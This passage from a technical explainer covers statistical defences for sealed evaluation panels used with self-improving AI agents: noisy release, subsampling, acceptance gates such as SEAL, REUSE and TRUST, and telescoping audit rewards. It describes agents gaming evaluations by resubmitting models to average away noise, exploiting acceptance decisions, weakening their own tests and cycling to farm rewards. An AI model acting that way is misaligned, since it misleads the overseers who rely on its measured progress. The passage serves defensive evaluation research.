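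No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50% on these labels, but with an ordinary holdout, the vote scored over 63% on both the training data and the holdout. This is the same effect as in the earlier vote among random guessers, with attributes in place of guessers. Cross-validation would not have helped, because it would have used the same data to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

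When the analyst had access to the holdout only through Thresholdout, the classifier's holdout accuracy stayed close to its accuracy on fresh data, and the reported accuracy was correct to within about the four-point threshold. In a second version, 20 attributes had a weak but real relationship to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Each result comes from 100 repetitions. The experimenters used less noise than their proof requires, and Gaussian noise instead of Laplace, so the experiment shows that Thresholdout kept this analyst from overfitting to the holdout, but not that it would do so for every analyst.

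### From k to √k

Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, worked out how many items an operator needs to answer k adaptive queries to within a margin α. The number is on the order of k/α² if the operator releases exact panel averages, but only √k/α² if it adds suitable noise. The lower figure is consistent with the limit of about n² answers from n items for efficient mechanisms.

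For a margin of two points, 1/α² is 2,500. With 50 releases, the panel size falls from about 125,000 to 18,000, a factor of seven. With 500 releases, it falls from 1.25 million to 56,000, a factor of 22. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the requirement grows but not how many tasks to collect.

### Drawing a fresh sample for each answer

An operator can also add noise by scoring each submission on only part of the panel. The simplest design splits the panel into separate slices and uses each slice once. Earlier answers then reveal nothing about the items used for the next one, but a panel of 5,000 items allows only 50 answers if each slice has 100 items.

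In *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Blanc (2023) analyses a design that reuses the items. For each answer, the operator draws an item at random, records a pass or fail, returns the item to the pool, and repeats this a set number of times. The agent sees only the share of passes, not which items were drawn. With 100 draws from 5,000 tasks, any given item has about a 2% chance of affecting the answer.

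If a query reads w items and has r possible results, Blanc proves that it adds at most

4w(r − 1)/n

nats to the limit on what the answers reveal about the panel. A single pass/fail draw adds 4/n, so an answer based on 100 draws adds at most 0.08 nats, or 0.12 bits. An exact score can carry 12.3 bits. The table combines this with Russo and Zou's limit on the average overfit gap, for 50 answers about models that pass 70% of 5,000 tasks.

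| Draws per answer | Limit on information from 50 answers | Typical error in each answer | Limit on average overfit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 bits | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 11.5 bits | 3.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 500 | 28.9 bits | 2.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 57.7 bits | 1.4 points | 6.3 points |

For 50 exact scores, the same method gives an upper limit of about 21 points on the average gap. These limits apply only to the average, so the gap in a single run can be larger.

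Fresh draws make the pool last longer, but each answer still leaks more information about the same 5,000 tasks. Fifty answers of 100 draws use each task once on average. After 5,000 such answers, the limit on the average gap has grown from 2 points to 20. In the attack by Mittal and Gupta, fresh subsampling was enough to keep the gap below their threshold for honest error.

Subsampling also saves computation. For a large number k of adaptive answers, Blanc's mechanism needs to read only about n/√k of the n items each time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is roughly 700 of 5,000 items for 50 answers. The answers are also more precise for very good or very bad models. At a true score of 98%, the typical error is about a third of the error at 70%.

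### The proven constants demand large panels

The proven guarantees for noise are too weak to show it beating exact scores as easily as the √k rate suggests. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) gives an explicit margin for Gaussian noise. The table compares that margin, at 95% confidence, with the margins for exact scores (from the counting theorem) and for using a separate slice for each release.

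| Design | Margin, 50 releases, 5,000 tasks | Margin, 500 releases, 5,000 tasks | Tasks for 2 points, 50 releases | Tasks for 2 points, 500 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 20.7 points | 65 points | 859,000 | 10.1 million |
| A separate slice each time | 19.5 points | 70 points | 475,000 | 6.2 million |
| Gaussian noise | 22 points | 38 points | 600,000 | 1.8 million |

For a two-point margin over 50 releases, noise needs fewer tasks than exact scores but more than separate slices. On a panel of 5,000 tasks, noise gives the widest margin of the three for 50 releases and becomes the narrowest only at around 70. Reaching the 22-point margin requires noise with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The bound by Jung and colleagues gives 33 points in the same case, although it does better when the operator wants much higher confidence. Thresholdout's original proof is more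 demanding still, requiring about 1.3 million tasks to allow a single disagreement for 50 submissions and a 10-point margin.

Better proofs for Gaussian noise may not help much. Rogers and colleagues built an attack that, on 5,000 records, produced a typical error within a factor of 2.5 of their proven limit, even with 50,000 queries. The theorems must also cover agents that deliberately try to overfit, which is a larger problem.

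Rogers and colleagues therefore propose Guess and Check, which lets the margin depend on how the run goes. The operator splits the panel at random into a guess set and a holdout, then uses any method, such as adding noise to the guess-set score, to produce an estimate and a margin. If the holdout score is close enough to the estimate to confirm the guess, the agent receives the estimate and margin unchanged. Otherwise, the agent receives a rounded holdout score, and later guesses must pass a stricter check. Confirmations reveal little, so the allowance for error depends mostly on how many guesses fail.

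In the running example, suppose the operator keeps 2,500 tasks as the holdout and no guess fails. At the fiftieth answer, the holdout score has a tolerance of 5.0 points, so the operator can certify a guess within two points of that score with a margin of 7.0 points. This margin is far smaller than 22 points, but the operator can't promise it before the run.

In tests by Rogers and colleagues, Guess and Check answered about 100 times as many queries as the best Gaussian guarantee allowed, and it beat slicing with as few as 2,000 records. In one run with 30,000 records and 40,000 queries, only four guesses failed, and the certified margin was almost always within twice the actual error. Most of the queries were non-adaptive, and the harder adaptive ones came at increasingly long intervals, so an agent that adapts at every step could cause more failures.

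### Averaging the noise away

An agent can reduce noise of 4.5 points to 0.9 by submitting the same model 25 times and averaging the answers. With enough repeats, it recovers the exact panel score, and the vote among guessers works again. Resubmission is a realistic risk, since some of the agents Chen and colleagues monitored did it.

The operator can store the first answer and return it whenever the same submission comes back. This stops exact repeats, but an agent can alter a trivial detail and present the model as new. Counting every answer against the agent's limit is more reliable. The composition rules hold whatever the agent submits, so they already cover 50 requests about one model. An agent that uses 25 of its 50 answers on one model has 25 left for everything else. With fresh subsampling, the operator counts the total number of draws in the same way.

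If a submission's visible and sealed scores clearly agree, Thresholdout returns the same visible score each time the agent resubmits it, so there is no noise to average out. Each repeat of a submission whose scores disagree uses up another unit of the budget.

### Losing small gains in the noise

Noise can also hide the progress the agent is trying to measure. If each score has noise of 4.5 points, the difference between two scores has noise of about 6.4. A model that is truly two points better than the last one would appear worse about 38% of the time. Late in a run, when real gains may be below one point, such scores would be nearly useless for choosing between versions.

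Fresh subsampling has the same problem if the operator scores the old and new models on different draws. With 200 draws each, the difference between two models that pass about 70% of tasks has a typical error of 4.6 points. The operator can avoid most of this error by running both models on the same 200 draws and releasing only the difference. If the models agree on 97.5% of tasks, most draws add nothing to the difference, and the typical error falls to 1.1 points. But each draw now has three possible results (better, worse or the same), so Blanc's limit on the leak doubles. Over 50 answers, the limit on the average overfit gap rises from 2.8 points to 4.0.

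With Thresholdout, the agent sees its visible score without noise as long as that score agrees with the hidden one, and it can follow changes of a fraction of a point. Agreement shows only that the visible score hasn't drifted far from the hidden one, so the agent needs enough visible data to measure small gains reliably.

### What privacy lets through

Differential privacy limits what the answers reveal about any single item, but it doesn't hide facts about the audit distribution. If most hidden tasks require database queries, replacing one task won't change that, and the agent can discover it by submitting models with different skills and comparing their noisy scores. The mechanism has to reveal such facts because a model's true score is one of them. As with any other release design, an operator who wants to keep the evaluation's subject secret must restrict the labels and the kinds of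 question the agent can ask.

Learning about one item may reveal others that resemble it, such as 20 tasks from the same software project. Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one item to ε, but the limit for changing all 20 is 20ε. With ε = 0.01 for the whole run, changing all 20 tasks could make some transcripts 22% more likely, compared with 1% for changing one task. To protect the whole project, the operator can treat it as one item, average its 20 results into one score between 0 and 1, and set the noise by the number of projects. A panel of 5,000 tasks from 250 projects then counts as 250 items, so the noise must be 20 times as large for the same ε.

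## Telling the agent only whether a change was accepted

A gate withholds the scores instead of adding noise to them. It compares the new version that the agent proposes (the *candidate*) with the version now in use (the *incumbent*) and reports to the agent only whether the candidate replaced the incumbent.

### A hidden audit alongside the agent's own tests

Guo and colleagues built a gate called SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop) for the game-playing agents whose own tests had proved so unreliable. The agents still write and use those tests, but the tests no longer decide what stays. Each round works as follows:

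1. The agent submits a new program together with a new set of tests.
2. The agent's tests run, and the agent can use the results for debugging.
3. The operator's code plays the candidate and the incumbent on hidden instances of the game, which gives them audit scores c and b.
4. SEAL accepts the candidate if c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|), where ρ is a relative tolerance and δ_min is the smallest tolerance allowed.
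5. If the candidate fails, the operator restores the incumbent's program and its tests. The agent sees "accept" or "reject" and nothing else.

Restoring the tests along with the program prevents a rejected candidate from leaving weaker tests behind. The audit instances are separate from the final evaluation, so using the gate repeatedly doesn't make that evaluation less reliable.

Guo and colleagues give a short argument against letting the agent decide whether to accept a change. Improving and regressing candidates may produce nearly the same evidence in the agent's own tests. If no observable event differs in probability by more than 20 percentage points between the two cases, the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates of any gate that uses only this evidence must add up to at least 80%. Outside evidence helps only if it distinguishes the two cases better.

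The main experiment used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Six language models each had three runs of ten rounds. A random player scores 1.7 and a human about 30. The table gives each model's average final score in the hidden deployment evaluation over its three runs, along with half the difference between its best and worst runs.

| Model | No gate | SEAL, one bit | Same audit, scores revealed |
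|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

SEAL beat the ungated runs with every model. Revealing the audit scores after a rejection lowered the average for five of the six models and raised it for none. If revealing the scores made no difference, all five changes would be decreases about 3% of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain, because Doubao accounts for more than half of the total difference between the last two columns, and its three runs under SEAL were 52 points apart.

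The conditions in this table also differed in how many candidates they allowed. In a smaller comparison with four models and equal numbers of candidates, the average final score was 7.7 without a gate and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used the agent's own tests and restored the incumbent after a rejection reached 13.9. Most of the benefit in this comparison came from not overwriting a good program, and the hidden audit added only 1.5 points on average.

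An audit can also accept the wrong change. In one long run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEAL accepted a candidate whose audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while its deployment score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected the next 19 candidates, which all scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on the audit. Rejecting them prevented some large losses, but the agent never recovered the 3.8 deployment points it had already lost.

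Across three other games and four models, SEAL raised the final score in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in two and lowered it in one. The ties were in Pong, where two models got the worst possible score with or without the gate, which can preserve a good program only if the agent finds one.

### How small tolerated losses add up

SEAL allows small losses because audit scores are noisy. A gate that required a score at least as high as the incumbent's would reject a harmless change about half the time. But SEAL compares each candidate with the current incumbent, and every accepted candidate becomes the new incumbent, so small losses can add up.

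Suppose ρ is 5% and the incumbent passes 3,500 of the 5,000 hidden tasks in the running example. SEAL would accept a candidate that passes 3,325, and then one that passes 3,159. After ten such losses, the share of the original score that remains is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The pass rate has fallen from 70% to 42%, while the agent has seen ten acceptances in a row. A tolerance of 1% has almost the same effect over 50 acceptances, since 0.99⁵⁰ is also about 0.60. Changes that go wrong at random are unlikely to produce such a streak, but an agent that keeps simplifying its program, or keeps improving its own tests at the expense of the real task, could.

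The operator can prevent this by also comparing each candidate's score with the best audit score of any accepted version. The panel score then can't fall more than one tolerance below its peak. The peak is probably partly due to luck, so this rule will reject harmless changes somewhat more often.

A stricter rule, from *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, accepts a candidate change only if the lower bound on its overall gain is positive. With high probability, the agent's total improvement is at least the sum of the accepted changes' lower bounds, even when later changes depend on earlier ones. But the operator has to refresh the reference data after every acceptance, so a run with many accepted changes needs a lot of fresh data.

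That rule also stops working when the agent already passes nearly all tasks. It counts the largest change it allows on tasks the agent already solves as a loss. Suppose it allows an average change of 5 points on those tasks, and the estimates could be off by a total of 3 points. Once the agent passes about 92% of tasks, too few failures remain for any gain to outweigh the assumed loss and the possible error. Another rule in the same paper uses evidence about each candidate's actual losses and can confirm gains beyond that point.

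### What an acceptance reveals

Keeping one panel for the whole run avoids the need for new data, but the gate's decisions then reveal information about the panel. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* objects that earlier gates either treat each candidate as independent of the panel or restrict the feedback without accounting for what the decisions reveal. An acceptance changes which version the agent edits next and suggests what kind of edit suits these particular tasks. Later candidates therefore depend on the panel, just as they do when the agent sees scores.

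These decisions can carry a lot of information over a long run. Suppose the agent offers eight candidates in each of 200 rounds and learns which one, if any, the gate accepted. Each message has nine possible values, so the run can release up to 634 bits, slightly more than 50 exact scores on a 5,000-task evaluation would release.

Most of those histories contain far more acceptances than a strict gate would allow. With exactly six acceptances in 200 rounds, the possible histories amount to only about 54 bits. The paper's gate, REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), exploits this difference.

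### Testing each change against every possible history

REUSE guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that a whole run contains no *false promotions*, which are acceptances of candidates that are no better than the incumbent on the audit distribution. The guarantee requires that the operator draw the panel independently of everything that shapes the search at the start, and that the panel then influence the agent only through the gate's decisions. The agent may use its development data in any way.

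The gate runs both versions on the same tasks and ignores every task on which they get the same result. Let n₊ be the number of tasks that only the candidate passes, n₋ the number that only the incumbent passes, and M their sum. If the candidate is no better, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each disagreement. The *paired sign test* therefore calculates

p-value = Pr( at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin )

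Suppose two versions disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 tasks, and the candidate wins 560 and loses 440, so its panel score is 1.2 points higher. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times would land heads at least 560 times in only about one of 12,000 attempts, so the result is strong evidence for a single candidate chosen in advance.

For an adaptive agent, REUSE has to cover every candidate that the agent might have submitted. Suppose the gate has accepted p candidates before round t, with K candidates in each round. Those acceptances could have fallen in any p of the t − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. The number of possible histories is

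C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b places from a. REUSE gives each candidate in round t an error allowance of

δ(t, p) = α · w_t · v_p / ( C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹ )

Here α is the allowed chance of error for the whole run, such as 5%. The weights w_t = 1/[t(t + 1)] divide α among the rounds, and the weights v_p = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] divide it among the possible numbers of acceptances. Each set of weights adds up to one over an unlimited run, so the operator doesn't have to fix the number of rounds in advance.

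The proof uses the same idea as the counting theorem. Each possible history leads to one incumbent and one set of K candidates. These can all be listed before the operator draws the panel, so the sign test is valid for every comparison on the list. For a given t and p, there are C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ histories with K candidates each, and multiplying the total number of comparisons by δ(t, p) gives α · w_t · v_p. These amounts sum to at most α over all rounds and all numbers of acceptances, so by the union bound the chance of any error in the whole run is at most α.

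REUSE divides each allowance between the sign test and a lower bound on the size of the gain. The table shows the smallest true gain that the gate can reliably detect when the division is equal, α is 5%, and each round has eight candidates that disagree with the incumbent on 10% of 10,000 tasks. The paper's formula is

smallest detectable gain ≈ √( 2d · ln(2/δ(t, p)) / n )

where d is the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree.

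| Round | Earlier acceptances | Possible histories | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 2 | 2,304 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2.3 trillion | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7 × 10²² | 3.8 points |

The formula is an approximation for large panels, and there is no sharp cut-off. In round 1, the exact test accepts a candidate that wins at least 551 of 1,000 disagreements, a panel gain of about 1.0 point. A candidate with a true gain of 1.2 points would pass about 70% of the time.

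An acceptance increases the gain required for the next one more than a rejection does. An agent that waits 99 rounds for its first acceptance needs a gain of 1.8 points, while one that has already had five acceptances needs 3.1. The agent therefore benefits from submitting small improvements together, as it did with the Ladder.

The running example has 5,000 tasks and one candidate per submission. If the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, the first submission needs a gain of about 1.4 points, and the fiftieth, after six acceptances, needs about 3.6. If they disagree on only 2.5%, those figures fall to 0.7 and 1.8.

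### The forest-cover experiment

The paper tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting which type of forest grows on a patch of land. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds. Thirty runs used a panel of 2,000 examples and 30 used a panel of 10,000. The experimenters measured every accepted change on 50,000 further examples and called it false if its measured gain was zero or less.

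Seven other acceptance methods faced the same task. Five accepted whichever candidate had the largest gain on the panel. The simplest of these, "best of eight", always edited the incumbent, and the other four resembled published self-improvement systems. The SICA-style method also edited the incumbent, but it showed the agent the best-scoring versions from earlier in the run. The DGM-style, Elite and Niche-elite methods could edit an earlier version instead of the incumbent. The last two methods used a paired test that did not account for adaptive candidates. One applied it to every candidate at the 5% level, and the other split the 5% across the 1,600 comparisons a run could contain.

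| Acceptance method | False / all accepted, 2,000 items | True gain | False / all accepted, 10,000 items | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| SICA-style | 72 / 370 | 6.36 | 62 / 376 | 6.56 |
| DGM-style | 34 / 193 | 3.89 | 18 / 217 | 4.03 |
| Elite | 89 / 429 | 6.72 | 59 / 410 | 6.85 |
| Niche-elite | 71 / 370 | 6.46 | 44 / 373 | 6.37 |
| Paired test at 5% each | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
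| Paired test, 5% divided by 1,600 | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

The gains are average improvements over the starting program, in percentage points. With 2,000 items, between 17.6% and 20.7% of acceptances were false for the five methods without a test. None of REUSE's 274 acceptances were false, and its average gain was within 0.04 points of the best method's at both panel sizes.

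Those averages understate the gate's drawbacks. With 2,000 items, REUSE's final gain ranged from 4.80 to 10.80 points across runs, compared with 5.45 to 7.37 for best of eight. Four unusually good runs raised REUSE's average, but its median gain was 6.93 points, below the 7.18 for best of eight.

REUSE also searched differently from the other methods, which tested candidates on the panel throughout and gave the agent the scores. In REUSE, the agent first worked on development data, and a draft went to the panel only after it had clearly improved results there. In a smaller set of runs with the same settings, this led to about four panel tests per run. A variant of REUSE that tested one candidate in every round accepted only 1.0 change per run with 2,000 items and 3.3 with 10,000, compared with 3.2 and 5.9 for the standard version. Good development data was therefore a large part of the reason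 the gate had little downside.

False promotions did little damage to the final program in this experiment. Best of eight made 75 of them with the smaller panel and still had the highest average gain, because most of them lost only a fraction of a point and later changes made up for the losses. The worst one under that method lost 0.89 points. The main benefit of REUSE here was a reliable record of which changes had helped.

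The experiment also does not show that a gate needs the extra allowance for adaptivity. The test that divided 5% by 1,600 had no false promotions either, and it gained 6.90 points with 10,000 items. The argument for counting histories depends on the proof, which covers agents that exploit the gate more skilfully than Qwen did.

A separate comparison weakened the development check to isolate the effect of the panel test, using only 500 development examples and a much lower bar for submission. REUSE accepted 47 candidates, all of them real improvements, and rejected all nine that were no better than the incumbent. Without the test, there were six false promotions across five of ten runs.

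REUSE also adds up the lower bounds on its accepted gains to give the operator a certificate, which the agent doesn't see. It averaged 0.92 points with 2,000 items and 2.67 with 10,000, far below the measured gains of 7.02 and 7.19. Comparing the final program with the starting one gave higher certificates, 3.10 and 5.33, because the calculation subtracts one margin of error instead of one for each accepted change. Neither certificate exceeded the measured gain in any of the 60 runs.

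### Why the bar has to rise

The paper's limit theorem shows that the increasing demands on later candidates are largely unavoidable for *threshold gates*, which accept a candidate when its panel gain, divided by its standard error, exceeds a set value. For these gates, a less cautious proof would not remove most of the increase.

The proof describes an agent that exploits such a gate using only the gate's decisions. The agent makes a tweak that helps on some tasks and hurts equally on others, so its true effect is zero. It combines the tweak with a small real improvement, chosen so that the gate accepts the candidate only if the tweak happens to help on the panel. Each accepted candidate is a real improvement, but the agent also learns from the acceptance that the tweak raises its score on the panel.

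After P acceptances, the agent submits a final candidate that applies all the lucky tweaks again and contains no new improvement. As in the vote among random guessers, the lucky gains add up faster than the random scatter, so the combined gain can pass a threshold that no single tweak could have passed.

If the threshold is √(2λ) standard errors, λ has to grow roughly as P·ln(Kt/P) to stop this agent. A fixed multiple of P isn't enough, because the agent can use more rounds for each acceptance and find luckier tweaks. The part of REUSE's bar that depends on past acceptances grows at nearly the same rate. But the theorem is about large panels and long runs, and its construction uses graded scores. The paper doesn't claim that every pass/fail gate has the same limit.

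### Limiting the share of bad changes

A guarantee of no false promotions can be too demanding for a small panel. With 200 tasks, one candidate per round and 30% disagreement, REUSE could reliably detect only gains of about 12 points, even in the first round. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee. Its gate, TRUST, limits the *false evolution rate*, the expected share of accepted changes whose true loss is at least some tolerance ε.

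TRUST collects its evidence as an *e-value*, which works like the balance of a gambler who starts with one unit. Before each hidden task, the gate bets a fraction η of the balance that the candidate is better than an unacceptable one. It then multiplies the balance by

1 + η·(Y − u)/u

where Y is 1 if only the candidate passes, ½ if both versions get the same result, and 0 if only the incumbent passes. On fresh items, u is (1 − ε)/2, the highest average Y that an unacceptable candidate can have. The balance of an unacceptable candidate therefore has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so the gate can stop and accept as soon as the balance is high enough.

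In the experiments, ε was 10 points and the allowed false evolution rate was 30% over 30 rounds. If the gate divides this 30% budget evenly across the rounds, the first candidate needs a balance of 100. A language model can shift the budget towards candidates that look promising, and its mistakes don't affect the guarantee. One bad change is a smaller share of the total after each acceptance, so the next test becomes easier relative to the remaining budget, whereas under REUSE it becomes harder.

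Gao and colleagues compared the gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models and 200 validation examples. They ran each combination of benchmark and model five times. A greedy gate kept any candidate with a higher validation score, and on average 45.59% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement on test data. For TRUST, the figure was 2.78%. TRUST's average gain was also slightly higher, at 24.8 points compared with 23.6 for the greedy gate. Two other gates, designed to prevent any false acceptance during the run, accepted a total of three changes across all the experiments.

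The 10-point tolerance permits the same kind of decline as SEAL's. Three accepted changes that each lose 9 points would lower the true score by 27 points without raising the false evolution rate. No decline near this size occurred in the experiments, where the largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points.

TRUST corrects for reused items by raising u by up to β, which the operator chooses. For each draw, the gate multiplies β by the chance of drawing an item it has already used, so the full correction applies once it has used the whole panel. The guarantee assumes that an unacceptable candidate's average Y on reused items is never more than β above the limit for fresh ones. Y maps differences between −1 and 1 onto a scale from 0 to 1, so the experiments' setting of β = 0.01 allows for 2 percentage points of false improvement. If an agent could inflate a candidate's score by 10 points,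 as the vote among 500 guessers did, β would have to be at least 0.05.

Gao and colleagues offer no way to estimate β from data. On one benchmark, the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement fell from 23.3% with no correction to 10% at β = 0.01 and zero at β = 0.03, but they tested only one agent and one kind of feedback. The right value depends on how much the agent learns about the validation items. If it sees examples of failed cases, it can tailor the next candidate to them, and a correction that was adequate for accept-or-reject answers may be far too small. REUSE doesn't require the operator to guess β, but its guarantee fails if the agent learns anything about the panel beyond the gate's decisions.

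## Paying the agent for audited improvement

A gate determines which changes are kept, but the agent learns little from its results. An operator can instead turn each panel result into a reward, so that training pushes the agent towards better results. Mittal and Gupta designed such a reward and worked out under what conditions an agent can't keep earning it without real improvement.

Mittal and Gupta's design builds on Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to reward an agent whenever its model of the world gets better at predicting, or compressing, its experiences. They measure that improvement on sealed data rather than on the agent's own experience.

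### Why the rewards add up to the net improvement

The measure is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. A model that gave it 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6. Let L_t be the model's average loss on the audit distribution after step t. The reward for that step is

r_t = L_{t−1} − L_t

The agent earns a positive reward when the loss falls and a negative one when it rises. Suppose the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.7, back up to 1.9 and then down to 1.5. The rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4. They add up to 0.5, which is the difference between the first loss and the last. This always happens, because each loss in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

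(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_{T−1} − L_T) = L₀ − L_T

This is a telescoping sum, so the agent's total reward depends only on its starting and final losses. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the agent can't earn more than its starting loss, however long it trains. If the answers are partly random, the maximum is lower, because no model can predict the random part.

The agent must not be able to influence the first score, because it could then start badly on purpose and earn a reward for the recovery. The operator can prevent this by scoring the starting model before the agent takes over.

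A model can also gain reward by judging its confidence better. A model that is right on 70% of yes/no questions but always gives its own answer a probability of 99% has a loss of 1.39. If it lowers that probability to 70%, the loss falls to 0.61 and it receives a reward of 0.78 without answering any more questions correctly. Mittal and Gupta therefore advise reading the reward as an improvement in probabilistic prediction, not necessarily in the number of correct answers. An operator who cares only about passes can use the failure rate as the loss and calculate the reward in the same way.

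### The limit on a finite panel

The operator can't observe L and has to use the average loss on the panel, written L̂. Suppose the uniform deviation is Δ, so that for every model the agent could reach, the panel loss is within Δ of the true loss. The first panel loss is then at most L₀ + Δ, and the last is at least L_T − Δ. Subtracting one from the other gives

total reward = L̂₀ − L̂_T ≤ (L₀ − L_T) + 2Δ

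The total overstates the true improvement by at most twice the uniform deviation. Mittal and Gupta checked the sum and this inequality with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

For N reachable models and a loss between 0 and R, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give

Δ = R·√( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 reachable models, 512 items, a loss capped at 4.6 and 95% confidence, this is

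Δ = 4.6 × √( ln(2 × 1,000/0.05) / 1,024 ) ≈ 0.47

and 2Δ is about 0.94. An agent that has earned 1.5 in total has therefore truly improved by at least 0.56, while an agent that has earned 0.9 may not have improved at all. For 1,000 models and the 5,000 pass/fail tasks of the running example, 2Δ is 6.5 percentage points.

### Where the cost of adaptivity has gone

The limit doesn't depend on the number of steps. The 0.94 stays the same whether the agent collects ten rewards or ten million, even if it adapts to each one. This seems to contradict the vote among random guessers, where every extra score made the panel less reliable.

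The difficulty now lies in the assumption about N, the number of models the agent can reach, because N grows with the agent's freedom to adapt. One thousand reachable models is very few. With the same 512 items and about 2³⁶⁴ reachable models, 2Δ is 4.6, and even the largest possible reward can't prove that the agent improved. Twelve adjustable 32-bit parameters already have more possible settings than that. Mittal and Gupta also give a version that groups nearly identical models together, but for simple linear models the logarithm of the number of groups still grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

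The limit gives no useful guarantee for a neural network that can memorise the panel. Such a network could have zero loss on the 512 items and the maximum loss everywhere else, so Δ is 4.6 and the limit allows an overstatement of 9.2, twice the largest possible reward. Mittal and Gupta tested this case by training a model directly on the panel. Its apparent progress was about +2.39, which would have earned the agent a large reward, but its progress on fresh items was negative.

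If the operator ensures that the agent learns about the panel only from its rewards, the counting theorem applies even to a very large network and gives a margin of 20.7 points for 50 exact scores on 5,000 tasks. The starting model needs a margin of only about 2 points, because it existed before the operator drew the panel. The total reward can therefore overstate the improvement by about 23 points, compared with 41 if the operator doubles the larger margin. The telescoping sum prevents repeated rewards for the same gain, but the operator still has to limit what the agent can learn from its rewards.

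### Rewards that break the sum

The sum works only if the operator subtracts losses as well as adding gains. If the operator in the running example rewarded every rise in the score and ignored every fall, an agent could alternate between a version that passes 70% of tasks and one that passes 68%. Each return to 70% would earn 2 points, so 50 submissions would earn 50 points even though the agent ended where it began. When Mittal and Gupta made a model cycle between two states, the signed rewards added up to −0.07, but counting only the gains gave 1.42. That second total would keep growing as long as the cycle continued.

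Researchers met this problem long before sealed audits. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces it to work by Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, and describes an agent that could run in circles, collecting rewards for "making progress", and never reach its goal. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested such a reward on an agent that had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. The agent earned a bonus for each step closer and lost nothing for steps away. No agent learned the task in 20 training runs. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares could earn about 2.0 in total, similar to the reward for reaching the goal.

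Noise produces cycles by itself, so an agent can benefit without planning one. Suppose the operator scores each submission on 200 random draws from the panel. For a model that passes 70% of tasks, two successive scores typically differ by 4.6 points by chance. If the operator rewards rises but ignores falls, 50 submissions of the same unchanged model earn about 90 points on average. If falls are subtracted and the operator uses each released score twice, first as the new score and then as the old one, the errors cancel except those in the first and last scores. If the operator instead draws new items for both models at every step, the errors don't cancel, and the typical error in the total after 50 steps is 32 points.

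The loss must also be measured on the sealed data. If the operator measures progress on the data the agent is currently studying, those data change at every step. The loss after one step is then not the starting loss for the next, so the intermediate losses don't cancel when the steps are added up. In Mittal and Gupta's test, total progress was between 29 and 30 when measured on the agent's own data, but between 0.72 and 0.74 on the sealed audit. Measuring on the agent's own data therefore overstated progress by a factor of about 40. When the experimenters biased the agent's data as far as their test allowed, progress on the sealed audit became slightly negative.

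Discounting can reward an agent for gains it later loses. Reinforcement learning often gives later rewards less weight, for example by multiplying them by 0.99 for each step of delay. An agent that gains 5 points now and loses them all 50 steps later has made no progress, but the loss counts for only 61% as much as the gain, leaving a net reward of about 2 points. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that under discounting, rewards for stepwise improvements don't add up exactly to the overall improvement, and suggests a single reward at the end as the simplest alternative.

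Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a different correction in 1999. Applied to audit loss, it gives a reward of L_{t−1} − γL_t, where γ is the discount factor. The discounted rewards add up to L₀ − γᵀL_T. The usual form of this method adds a hint to some other reward and sets the last term to zero so that the hint can't change which behaviour is best. The total is then L₀ whatever the agent does. An operator who uses audited progress as the only reward therefore has to keep the last term to give the agent a reason to improve.

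### Five releases under attack

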